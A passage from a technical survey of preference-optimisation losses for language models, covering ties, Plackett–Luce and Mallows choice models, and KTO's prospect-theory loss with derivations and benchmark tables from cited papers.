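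A choice model can depend only on rewards and still leave Z(x) in the loss. Suppose annotators may answer "none of these", and do so by comparing the responses with a fixed standard whose reward is zero. The probability of choosing y₁ is then exp(r₁)/(1 + Σ_j exp(r_j)). After the substitution, every term except the 1 contains Z(x)^β, so Z(x) doesn't cancel. Tang and Feng's first condition for their framework is that the prompt affects choices only through the rewards of the responses on offer. This model meets that condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee cancellation without the reward-difference rule.

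Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that DPO-type losses can be based on a theory of human choice that is broader than Bradley–Terry and allows people to abstain. They prove that any valid combination of reward and loss functions is compatible with any choice model in that theory, and that the loss need not be convex.

None of these models of the data changes the optimal policy for a given reward, or that policy's interpretation as a posterior under reverse KL. The feedback only determines what a learner can find out about r. The same substitution works with the f-DPO reward, because its λ(x) cancels in the same way. The resulting ranking loss is distinct from f-RPO, which estimates a divergence from ranked responses. Under forward KL, the ranking 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 in the example again has probability 0.486.

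### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, so developers usually discard pairs of responses that are similar in quality. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace Bradley–Terry with two older models that do give ties a probability.

Rao and Kupper's model assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold α. With ν = e^α,

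p(y₁ wins) = σ(d − α) and p(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

p(y₁ wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)) and p(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) p(y₁ wins).

All these probabilities depend only on d, so Z(x) cancels. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. The table gives the probabilities that y₁ wins, ties and loses.

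| d | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, –, 0.500 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731, –, 0.269 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.881, –, 0.119 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |

Whether discarding ties biases DPO depends on which model of ties is right. Under Davidson's model, wins outnumber losses by a factor of e^d, where d is the reward difference, exactly as in Bradley–Terry. Ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs therefore still estimates reward differences correctly, though it wastes data. Under Rao and Kupper's model, it overestimates them. With the tie parameter ν = 3, DPO would estimate a difference of 1 as 1.47 and a difference of 2 as 2.80.

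A tie is evidence that two rewards are close, so training on it pushes the policy to keep the reference's probability ratio between the two responses. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation with a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, reduced performance. When the researchers labelled the same pairs as ties and used either of the new losses, performance matched DPO on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference. Results were similar for summarisation, where they instead used a DPO model's own implicit rewards to identify ties.

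Models trained with the new losses also learned to recognise ties. At β = 0.1, the model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss correctly classified 71.7% of new tied pairs and 74.5% of clear pairs. Under the same decision rule, DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33.1% of tied pairs and 87.1% of clear pairs. Its accuracy on ties was low because it strongly favoured one response in most tied pairs.

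### What Plackett–Luce assumes

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing one response over another are exp(r₁ − r₂), regardless of the other options. This is called independence from irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when some responses are near-duplicates. Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses A and B, and a developer adds B′, a copy of B with a few words changed. People who prefer A still choose it, so A gets half of the first choices, and B and B′ get a quarter each. Fitting Plackett–Luce to these first choices gives A a higher reward than B. In full rankings, however, B and B′ always appear next to each other, so A comes either first or last. Fitting the model to these rankings gives A a slightly lower reward than B.

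Disagreement between groups has a similar effect. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses as A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half as C ≻ B ≻ A, so B is a compromise. The next table shows the reward differences that minimise each loss given unlimited data.

| Feedback | Near-duplicates: A minus B | Two groups: B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Best of three | 0.69 | −∞ |
| Full ranking | −0.25 | 0.35 |

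The annotators' opinions are the same in every row, and only the form of their feedback changes. A small penalty magnifies the discrepancies between rows. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, then at β = 0.1 best-of-three feedback would make A 1,024 times as probable as B, while full rankings would make A about a twelfth as probable as B. Developers can easily get near-duplicates when they sample several responses from one model.

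Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, notes that the Plackett–Luce formula is the same as the partial likelihood of the Cox model from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks of dying stays constant over time. For ratings, the corresponding assumption rules out a pair in which one response gets middling scores from everyone while the other gets very high scores from some people and very low scores from others. Nagpal concludes that Plackett–Luce will probably misestimate preferences on polarising subjects. The paper is a short mathematical argument without experiments.

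Other random utility models can relax the assumption and keep the cancellation. Tang and Feng mention the nested logit and probit models, which allow the noise in similar responses to be correlated. Using these models requires specifying or estimating which responses are similar. If the noise is independent and identically distributed, no random utility model can represent majority preferences that form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Modelling such cycles requires a different objective.

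When the Plackett–Luce model is wrong, the loss recovers a reward that is a compromise between incompatible pieces of feedback and depends on which sets of responses annotators saw. The fitted policy is optimal for that reward, so under reverse KL, where the policy is a posterior, the evidence in it may not describe any actual annotator's preferences.

Even when the Plackett–Luce model is correct, the optimal policy does not reproduce people's choice probabilities. In the example, annotators choosing among all three responses would pick them with probabilities (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies these by the reference policy's probabilities and renormalises, which gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). A smaller β exaggerates majority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy, the optimal policy at β = 0.01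 gives that response about 98% of their combined probability.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this mismatch a bias and show that switching to another f-divergence does not remove it. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the policy's entropy, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r) and so equal to the choice probabilities. They restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language, because without a reference policy nothing else keeps the text fluent. In their experiments, the method reduced the KL divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching choice probabilities makes sense for questions of taste, but if 30% of annotators choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a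 model that matches them will give that answer 30% of the time.

### Models that use only the order

Mallows models start from a central ranking and make other rankings exponentially less likely the further they are from it. A dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1 determines how quickly the probability falls, and a small φ means that people largely agree. *MallowsPO* (2024) brought these models into preference optimisation and let the dispersion vary by prompt, since people mostly agree on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" but disagree more about open questions. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the method estimates dispersion from the entropy of the model's predictions and gives less weight to prompts on which people probably disagree. The weight is the same for every response to a prompt, so Z(x) still cancels.

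Tang and Feng's framework, ranked choice preference optimisation, includes both Plackett–Luce and a Mallows model that measures the distance between rankings by the "reverse major index". They chose this distance because it gives the choice probabilities a simple form. The response in place m of the central ranking of a set S wins with probability

φ^(m−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(|S|−1)).

With φ = 0.5 and three responses, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In a pair, the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however much better it is.

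The likelihood uses only the signs of reward differences, so the normalising constant drops out, but the reward can no longer be recovered from the feedback. In the three-response example, every policy whose ratio π/π_ref is largest for response 3 and smallest for response 1 fits the data equally well. The likelihood therefore identifies the order of these ratios but not the optimal policy.

It is also a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Tang and Feng therefore replace each step with a sigmoid. For a winner y_w chosen from S, the loss becomes

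−log φ(x) Σ_{y≠y_w} σ( r̂_θ(x, y) − r̂_θ(x, y_w) ).

With this change, minimising the loss no longer gives the penalised optimum. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ in 60% of comparisons, and let u be their difference in implicit reward. The DPO loss is minimised at u = log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The smoothed Mallows loss is proportional to 0.6σ(−u) + 0.4σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows, so no finite u minimises it. As a result, β no longer determines how far the ideal policy is from the reference, and the result depends on when training stops. The advantage is that a few wrong labels do little damage, because a pair whose label strongly contradicts the model has almost no gradient.

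### Do rankings improve training?

Tang and Feng compared the methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. They generated several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to label the preferences. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained models' answers. The table shows win rates in per cent. The "adjusted" column corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, and "softmax" refers to the Plackett–Luce losses.

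| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO | All pairs from the top-2 ranking | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Softmax | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Softmax | Top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

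Larger sets of responses improved results with the softmax loss on both benchmarks, but the 8-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappears after the adjustment for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. Asking for a second choice made no clear difference with the softmax loss. With the Mallows loss, it raised the unadjusted score by 1.8 points, close to the standard error of 1.7 for each score. Longer rankings did not help further, with 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four. The choice of loss mattered at least as much as the form of feedback, since on both unadjusted measures the Mallows loss did better with one pair than the softmax loss did with five responses.

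Turning rankings into pairs gave the worst results in the table, even though the pairwise and ranking losses have the same optimum under Plackett–Luce. The shared optimum matters little here because the rankings come from a reward model, which always puts the same responses in the same order. Without label noise, the losses have no finite minimum, so the experiment compares how they behave over limited training.

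Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, tested rankings whose order is known by construction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a detailed caption for each video, then added errors one at a time, such as a wrong object or action, so that each new caption kept all the earlier errors. The researchers built about 8,000 training chains from each of two video datasets and trained two vision-language models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The training methods included DPO, which used the top two captions of each chain; multi-preference optimisation (MPO), which contrasted the top caption with all the others; and Plackett–Luce DPO, which used the full ranking. The table shows scores out of ten on the PE-Video dataset, with Claude as the judge.

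| Training | PerceptionLM, relevance | PerceptionLM, descriptiveness | Qwen, relevance | Qwen, descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 6.04 | 6.74 | 6.12 |
| Supervised | 6.35 | 5.60 | 7.31 | 7.24 |
| DPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 7.25 |
| MPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Plackett–Luce | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

The comparison with MPO is more informative because both methods use every caption, but only Plackett–Luce uses the full order. Plackett–Luce scored 0.10 to 0.13 points higher than MPO here, and it also scored highest, or tied for highest, on the other measures and the second dataset. This consistency makes a real effect plausible, but the gains are small compared with the gap of at least 1.2 points between DPO and supervised training on PerceptionLM. Blume and colleagues found that ranking helped only when they trained the vision encoder, the part of the model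 that processes the video, along with the language model.

Claude both wrote the captions and judged the results, so Blume and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second language model. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.72 on relevance, descriptiveness and the order of events. The caption chains suit Plackett–Luce unusually well, because every annotator would have to agree that a caption with an extra error is worse. Human rankings of open-ended answers are more likely to contain the near-duplicates and divided opinions that distort the fitted rewards.

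## KTO: learning from single desirable and undesirable responses

Much everyday feedback on language models is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, with no second response to compare it with. Such unpaired labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, but they do not fit the DPO derivation. Suppose a person marks a response as desirable with probability σ(r(x, y)). Substituting the reparameterised reward gives

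p(desirable | x, y) = σ( β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) ),

and there is no second reward to cancel β log Z(x). In the three-response example with β = 1, people would approve of responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.500, 0.731 and 0.881. The implicit rewards alone would give 0.317, 0.558 and 0.774. The labels depend on how high the rewards are, while the optimal policy determines only the differences between them.

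A loss for unpaired labels therefore needs something else to subtract. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of a reference point from psychology. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, compares each response's implicit reward with the policy's average.

### The value function of prospect theory

Prospect theory is an account, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In their experiments, people stated what certain sum they would accept in place of a gamble. Kahneman and Tversky described the subjective value of an outcome z with the function

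v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀.

KTO uses three features of this function. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀. They feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size (loss aversion), with a median λ of 2.25. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), with a median α of 0.88. With these medians, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −129. A gamble that wins $100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses $100 has an expected value of $60, but under this function it is worth only as much as a certain gain of about $30.

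The full theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out, on the grounds that people never see the whole distribution of a model's responses.

KTO replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function with the logistic function σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves are concave for gains and convex for losses, but the logistic function levels off for large gains, whereas under the power function doubling a gain of any size multiplies its value by 1.84. The logistic function's slope is the same at equal distances on either side of the reference point, so loss aversion has to come from separate weights.

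### The loss

Let t be the implicit reward of a response minus the reference point:

t = β( log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − z₀ ), with z₀ = KL(π_θ‖π_ref) for the prompt x.

The value of a desirable response is λ_D σ(t), and the value of an undesirable one is λ_U σ(−t), where λ_D and λ_U are positive weights. The KTO loss is

L_KTO = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ],

where v is the value just defined and λ_y is λ_D or λ_U according to the label. The term λ_y only keeps the loss from being negative. A desirable response thus contributes λ_D σ(−t) and an undesirable one λ_U σ(t). Training lowers the loss by raising t for desirable responses and reducing it for undesirable ones.

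The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, so t measures how far a response's implicit reward is above or below the policy's average. This choice does remove the normalising constant. At the RLHF optimum π*, the implicit reward is r − β log Z(x) and its average is E_π*[r] − β log Z(x). The constant cancels, leaving

t = r(x, y) − E_π*[r].

In the example, the values of t at π* are −1.064, −0.064 and 0.936, which are the true rewards minus their average of 1.064. This does not imply that the KTO loss is smallest at π*.

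Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point prevents crude solutions, because if a model raises the probability of a desirable response in a way that also moves it far from the reference policy, z₀ rises too and t may not improve. However, they treat z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes training more stable but means that the gradient does not directly penalise divergence. The reference point only affects how strongly training acts on each response, by determining where the response lies on the logistic curve.

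### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many responses from the policy at every step. KTO instead uses the responses already in the batch and pairs each prompt with the response to the next one. For m examples,

ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) Σ_i log( π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i)/π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ) ),

where y_{m+1} means y₁. All the examples in the batch share this estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using each prompt's own response because annotators or developers often chose it as a particularly good or bad one, which would make its implicit reward unrepresentative.

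Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the KL divergence is biased. A true KL divergence averages over text that the policy is likely to produce, but the estimate uses mismatched responses, most of which do not answer the prompt. They defend the bias by noting that people also judge by whatever examples come easily to mind. When the starting model has already had supervised training on the desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and they suggest setting it to zero.

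The normalising constant also cancels less completely when prompts share one estimate. It differs between prompts, so a single number cannot remove it from all of them, and a response can look good or bad partly because of its prompt.

### Very high and very low implicit rewards

The gradient of the loss on a desirable response is −λ_D β σ(t)σ(−t) times the gradient of its log-probability. For an undesirable response, the sign flips and λ_U replaces λ_D. The factor σ(t)σ(−t) is largest at the reference point and falls towards zero on both sides. In DPO, the loser's implicit reward serves as the reference point for the winner, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table gives the strength of the update in multiples of β, with λ_D = 1.

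| Implicit reward minus reference point | KTO, desirable response | DPO, winning response |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The methods differ most on examples that contradict the policy, which DPO emphasises and KTO largely ignores.

Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a proposition that a response's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its implicit reward, relative to the reference point, tends to plus or minus infinity. The result assumes that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. They see this as an advantage, because a response labelled desirable but with a very low implicit reward may be mislabelled. They also note that KTO may fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

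### Which policy the loss favours

The paper derives the ideal KTO policy only for two responses with contradictory labels. The more general result in this report is calculated from the published loss.

Suppose many people label the same response and a share q of them mark it as desirable. The expected loss on that response is

q λ_D σ(−t) + (1 − q) λ_U σ(t) = q λ_D + [ (1 − q)λ_U − q λ_D ] σ(t).

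The first term is constant, and the second is a fixed number times σ(t). If the bracket is negative, the loss keeps falling as t grows, and if it is positive, the loss keeps falling as t decreases. The expected loss therefore has no finite minimum for a response considered on its own. Training pushes the response up when

q > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U)

and down when q is below this threshold, which is one half if the weights are equal. A response with 51% approval and one with 99% approval have the same ideal value of t, namely infinity. A logarithmic loss would instead have its minimum where σ(t) = q. (Averages of bounded functions like this one also serve to estimate the total variation distance between desirable and undesirable responses.)

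The requirement that probabilities sum to one prevents every approved response from rising without limit. Take a finite set of responses to one prompt. Let d(y) be the share of the labels that fall on response y, and let m(y) = qλ_D − (1 − q)λ_U be its margin. Holding z₀ fixed, as the gradient does, the task is to maximise the sum of d(y)m(y)σ(t). Any response with a negative margin should have zero probability, provided that at least one response has a positive margin, because removing it raises the sum directly and frees probability for better responses. If β is below 1, as it usually is in practice, there is a single best way to divide the probability among the responses with positive margins, and it satisfies

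π(y|x) ∝ d(y) m(y) σ(t) σ(−t).

When β is small, σ(t)σ(−t) is close to 1/4 for all of these responses, so the reference policy nearly drops out of the formula and the policy is roughly proportional to d(y)m(y). The table shows the result for the example's reference policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with β = 0.1, equal weights, and approval shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Situation | Ideal KTO policy |
|---|---|
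| Each response gets a third of the labels | (0, 0.20, 0.80) |
| The same, but nobody approves of response 1 | (0, 0.20, 0.80) |
| The same, but the reference policy is uniform | (0, 0.20, 0.80) |
| Labels fall on responses in proportion to π_ref | (0, 0.43, 0.57) |
| Equal labels, but approval of response 2 falls to 0.45 | (0, 0, 1) |

The result is not a posterior, because it does not reweight the reference policy by graded evidence. Differences in approval below the threshold do not affect it, and here the reference policy has almost no effect either. The result also depends on how often annotators saw each response, even when approval rates stay the same. If the ideal policy has dropped a response, that response's reward cannot be recovered from the policy.

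By this calculation, if all the labels are "desirable" and β is small, the ideal policy reproduces the distribution of the training responses, which is also the aim of ordinary supervised training. One result from the paper is consistent with this. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on desirable responses alone with β = 0.01, the model averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for supervised training. With β = 0.1 it averaged 31.1.

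Real datasets rarely contain many labels for one response. If a prompt has only one response, the ideal policy always returns it if it is desirable and never returns it if it is undesirable. In the undesirable case, the loss leaves the rest of the distribution undetermined. A trained network doesn't reach these extremes because training stops early and the same weights handle every prompt. In effect, q then describes groups of similar responses rather than individual ones.

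The threshold also explains the recommended weights. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) should usually lie between 1 and 1.5. A ratio of 1 sets the threshold to the share of desirable labels in the dataset, so KTO makes responses more likely if their approval rate is above the dataset's average. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and λ_U = 1, the rule gives a λ_D between 10 and 15, which lowers the threshold to between 9.1% and 6.3% approval.

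### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a larger family, which they call human-aware losses (HALOs). A loss belongs to the family if, apart from a constant, it is an average over the data of terms of the form

a · v( r̂(x, y) − E_Q[r̂(x, y′)] ).

Here r̂ is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), which may be rescaled, and Q is the distribution of responses that supplies the reference point. The function v can be any non-decreasing function, and a can be any nonzero coefficient. Q may depend on the two policies, but v, a and the constant may not. In KTO, Q is the current policy. In DPO, Q puts all its weight on the losing response, v is log σ and a is −1. The paper proves that DPO and the clipped loss used in PPO both satisfy this definition.

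To test whether being a human-aware loss matters, the researchers compared two such losses, DPO and a simplified offline version of PPO, with two other methods. SLiC combines a margin between the winning and losing responses with supervised training, while conditional supervised training adds a marker for good or bad to each training response. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion, then used GPT-4 to compare their answers with the responses that supervised training would have used as targets. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but their advantage was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The offline PPO used rewards of +1 and −1 instead of a learned reward, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama.

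Comparing four methods that differ in many ways cannot isolate the effect of belonging to the family. The family's definition is also so broad that it requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, and even the identity function qualifies as v. A version of KTO with that function scored 6.1 on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 46.3 for the starting model.

### Rewards, values and contradictory labels

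The paper offers two theorems to explain why KTO might do better than DPO on the same data. By the first, rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount h(x) have the same optimal policy and the same Bradley–Terry probabilities, but they can give different human values. With β = 1 and a reference point of 1, for example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) have logistic values of 0.269, 0.500 and 0.731. Adding 3 to each reward gives 0.881, 0.953 and 0.982. Fitting preferences therefore does not determine how much people value the responses.

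The theorem assumes that the value function is logistic and, more importantly, that the reference point stays the same when the rewards change. In the definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average of the rewards, so adding h(x) to every reward would also raise the reference point by h(x) and leave the values unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to people whose expectations stay fixed, but not to the average that KTO is meant to subtract, which changes with the rewards.

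The second theorem considers two responses, a and b, where a share p > 1/2 of the labels favour a and the rest favour b. The optimal DPO policy still makes b more probable if

π_ref(b|x)/π_ref(a|x) > ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this happens when the reference policy makes b more than about 58 times as probable as a. KTO with λ_D = λ_U favours a regardless of the reference policy. The theorem in the main text states only that a KTO update raises the relative probability of a. The appendix states that the optimal KTO policy always returns a, which agrees with the calculation above.

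DPO shares this behaviour with RLHF, as in the three-response example. KTO's ideal policy follows the majority because it retains so little of the reference. That helps if the minority labels are mistakes, but a response with 49% support can also disappear. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### KTO compared with DPO

The main experiments used the same Pythia and Llama models, trained on a mixture of three preference datasets. The researchers converted each comparison into two examples, marking the winner as desirable and the loser as undesirable. After supervised training, KTO did about as well as DPO at all sizes. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The two larger Llama models did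 as well with KTO alone as with supervised training followed by KTO. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer answers that often continued into imaginary conversations.

KTO might have benefited from the pairing, since each desirable example still had an undesirable counterpart. To test this, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and the model still outperformed DPO. They also trained Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model beat the supervised target in 63.1% of GPT-4's judgements, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data. The 90% confidence intervals, about 3.6 points either way, overlap, so this result shows that KTO can work without pairs but not that it is better than DPO.

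Another set of experiments changed one part of KTO at a time. Training started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and made one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains mathematics word problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA contains questions in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
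| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log σ as value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, identity as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

KTO scores much higher than DPO on three of the benchmarks but lower on TydiQA. Most of the difference seems to come from the shape of the value function. When that function is log σ, KTO still learns from single labels but scores within 2.5 points of DPO on every benchmark in the table. This version has a finite optimum when people disagree about a response, but that evidently did not help here, perhaps because each response had only one label. Setting the reference point to zero lowered scores by about 4 points on each of the two reasoning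 benchmarks and hardly at all on AlpacaEval 2, so the reference point, which replaces the second response, matters less than the levelling-off of the value function.

On 214 prompts from OpenAssistant, human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the supervised target 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates on the full test set were 65.2% and 60.0%, which did not differ significantly.

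### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have been less consistent. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes trying KTO and DPO on a mixture of preference datasets and choosing DPO because it consistently gave better results and more appropriate answers. The developers already had paired responses, so KTO's main practical advantage did not apply.

Examples that are naturally labelled right or wrong make a more suitable test. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,830 examples in which reasoning led a model to a correct answer that it missed without reasoning, and 2,143 in which reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They trained three models on these examples and measured their percentage accuracy on factual questions.

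| Model | Test | Untrained | Supervised | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 34.10 | 34.43 | 35.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | SciQ | 67.10 | 68.20 | 69.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | NQ-Open | 29.92 | 28.45 | 29.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ | 68.40 | 65.80 | 66.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | NQ-Open | 2.85 | 10.94 | 8.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SciQ | 13.60 | 36.10 | 28.50 |

KTO beat supervised training by about one point on the two Qwen3 models, but it was worse than no training on the smaller one. On the third model, supervised training was clearly better. The researchers' method keeps KTO's loss but changes how much each part of the reasoning counts, and it was more accurate than plain KTO in all six comparisons. This suggests that one label for a long chain of reasoning gives too little information about which steps were good. *Step-KTO* (2025) addresses the same problem by applying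 binary labels to the steps of a mathematical solution as well as to the final answer.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it word by word. Computing the exact probability of a response is impractical for such a model, so they use a lower bound on its logarithm. They also replace z₀ with the average implicit reward of the labelled responses in the batch. Each response is then measured against good and bad responses to other prompts, which moves the method closer to a comparison. The trained model beat its starting point, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, in 65.9% of an automatic judge's comparisons after training on one dataset and 62.3% after another. Removing desirable examples did more harm than removing undesirable ones.

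Comparisons of DPO and KTO also depend on the learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times that of DPO, and recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a model with 8 billion parameters. But their main experiments used DPO's rate for both methods, which may have understated KTO's performance. Two later papers also used the same rate for both methods: *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁷, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁸. If KTO does worse at a shared rate, the cause may be insufficient training rather than the loss.

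### The argument for maximising utility

Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO as directly maximising the utility of a model's output, whereas DPO maximises the likelihood of recorded preferences. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a person can prefer one of two answers and find both useless. KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4, which gives the distinction some support, but that comparison involved one base model and one dataset.

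KTO's link to prospect theory is weaker than its name suggests. Kahneman and Tversky measured how people value sums of money, whereas the "outcome" in KTO is the logarithm of a ratio between two models' probabilities, which readers of the response never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues list as an open question which value functions describe how people perceive language. The loss also averages over labelled responses in a fixed dataset, so it does not measure the expected utility of the trained model's own responses.

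The settings closest to human behaviour did not work best either. By default the two weights are equal, which means no loss aversion, and the recommended range gives somewhat more weight to desirable responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to undesirable responses only for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most. When they gave undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human median of 2.25, the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

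Robust statistics offers a simpler explanation of KTO's results, one that requires no assumption about how people perceive gains and losses. Wrong labels are common in preference data, and KTO's loss limits the damage they do because it levels off, as the smoothed Mallows loss does. This would explain why replacing σ with log σ removed most of KTO's advantage over DPO.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), co-written by two of KTO's creators, revises the psychological account by restoring the weighting function that the original paper left out. The function models people's tendency to give extreme outcomes too much weight and moderate ones too little, a pattern that *Humanline* assumes carries over from money to text. The paper argues that training on a model's own fresh responses works better than training on a fixed dataset because fresh responses are closer to the distribution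 that people perceive. In its instruction-following experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on fixed data.

Liu and colleagues closed this gap by modifying losses including those of DPO and KTO. They periodically reset the reference model to a recent version of the policy and limited each token's probability ratio. The fixed data also had to be fairly probable under the reference model from the start. These results show that the changes are useful, but they do not establish that human perception is the reason, since limiting probability ratios was already a standard way to stabilise reinforcement learning.

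## Other ways to learn from single labelled responses

When each label applies to a single response, the term β log Z(x) stays in the loss. KTO removes it by subtracting an estimate of the policy's average implicit reward. Other methods compute a shift from the labelled data, train a second network to predict the term, or transform the reward so that the term has a known value. Unlike KTO, these methods all have an optimum of posterior form when the value used for the term is correct.

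### Why a logistic loss has a finite minimum

Suppose that a share q of people mark a response as desirable, and let t be its implicit reward plus a constant c(x) for the prompt. The logistic loss, the standard loss for training a two-way classifier, is

−q log σ(t) − (1 − q) log σ(−t).

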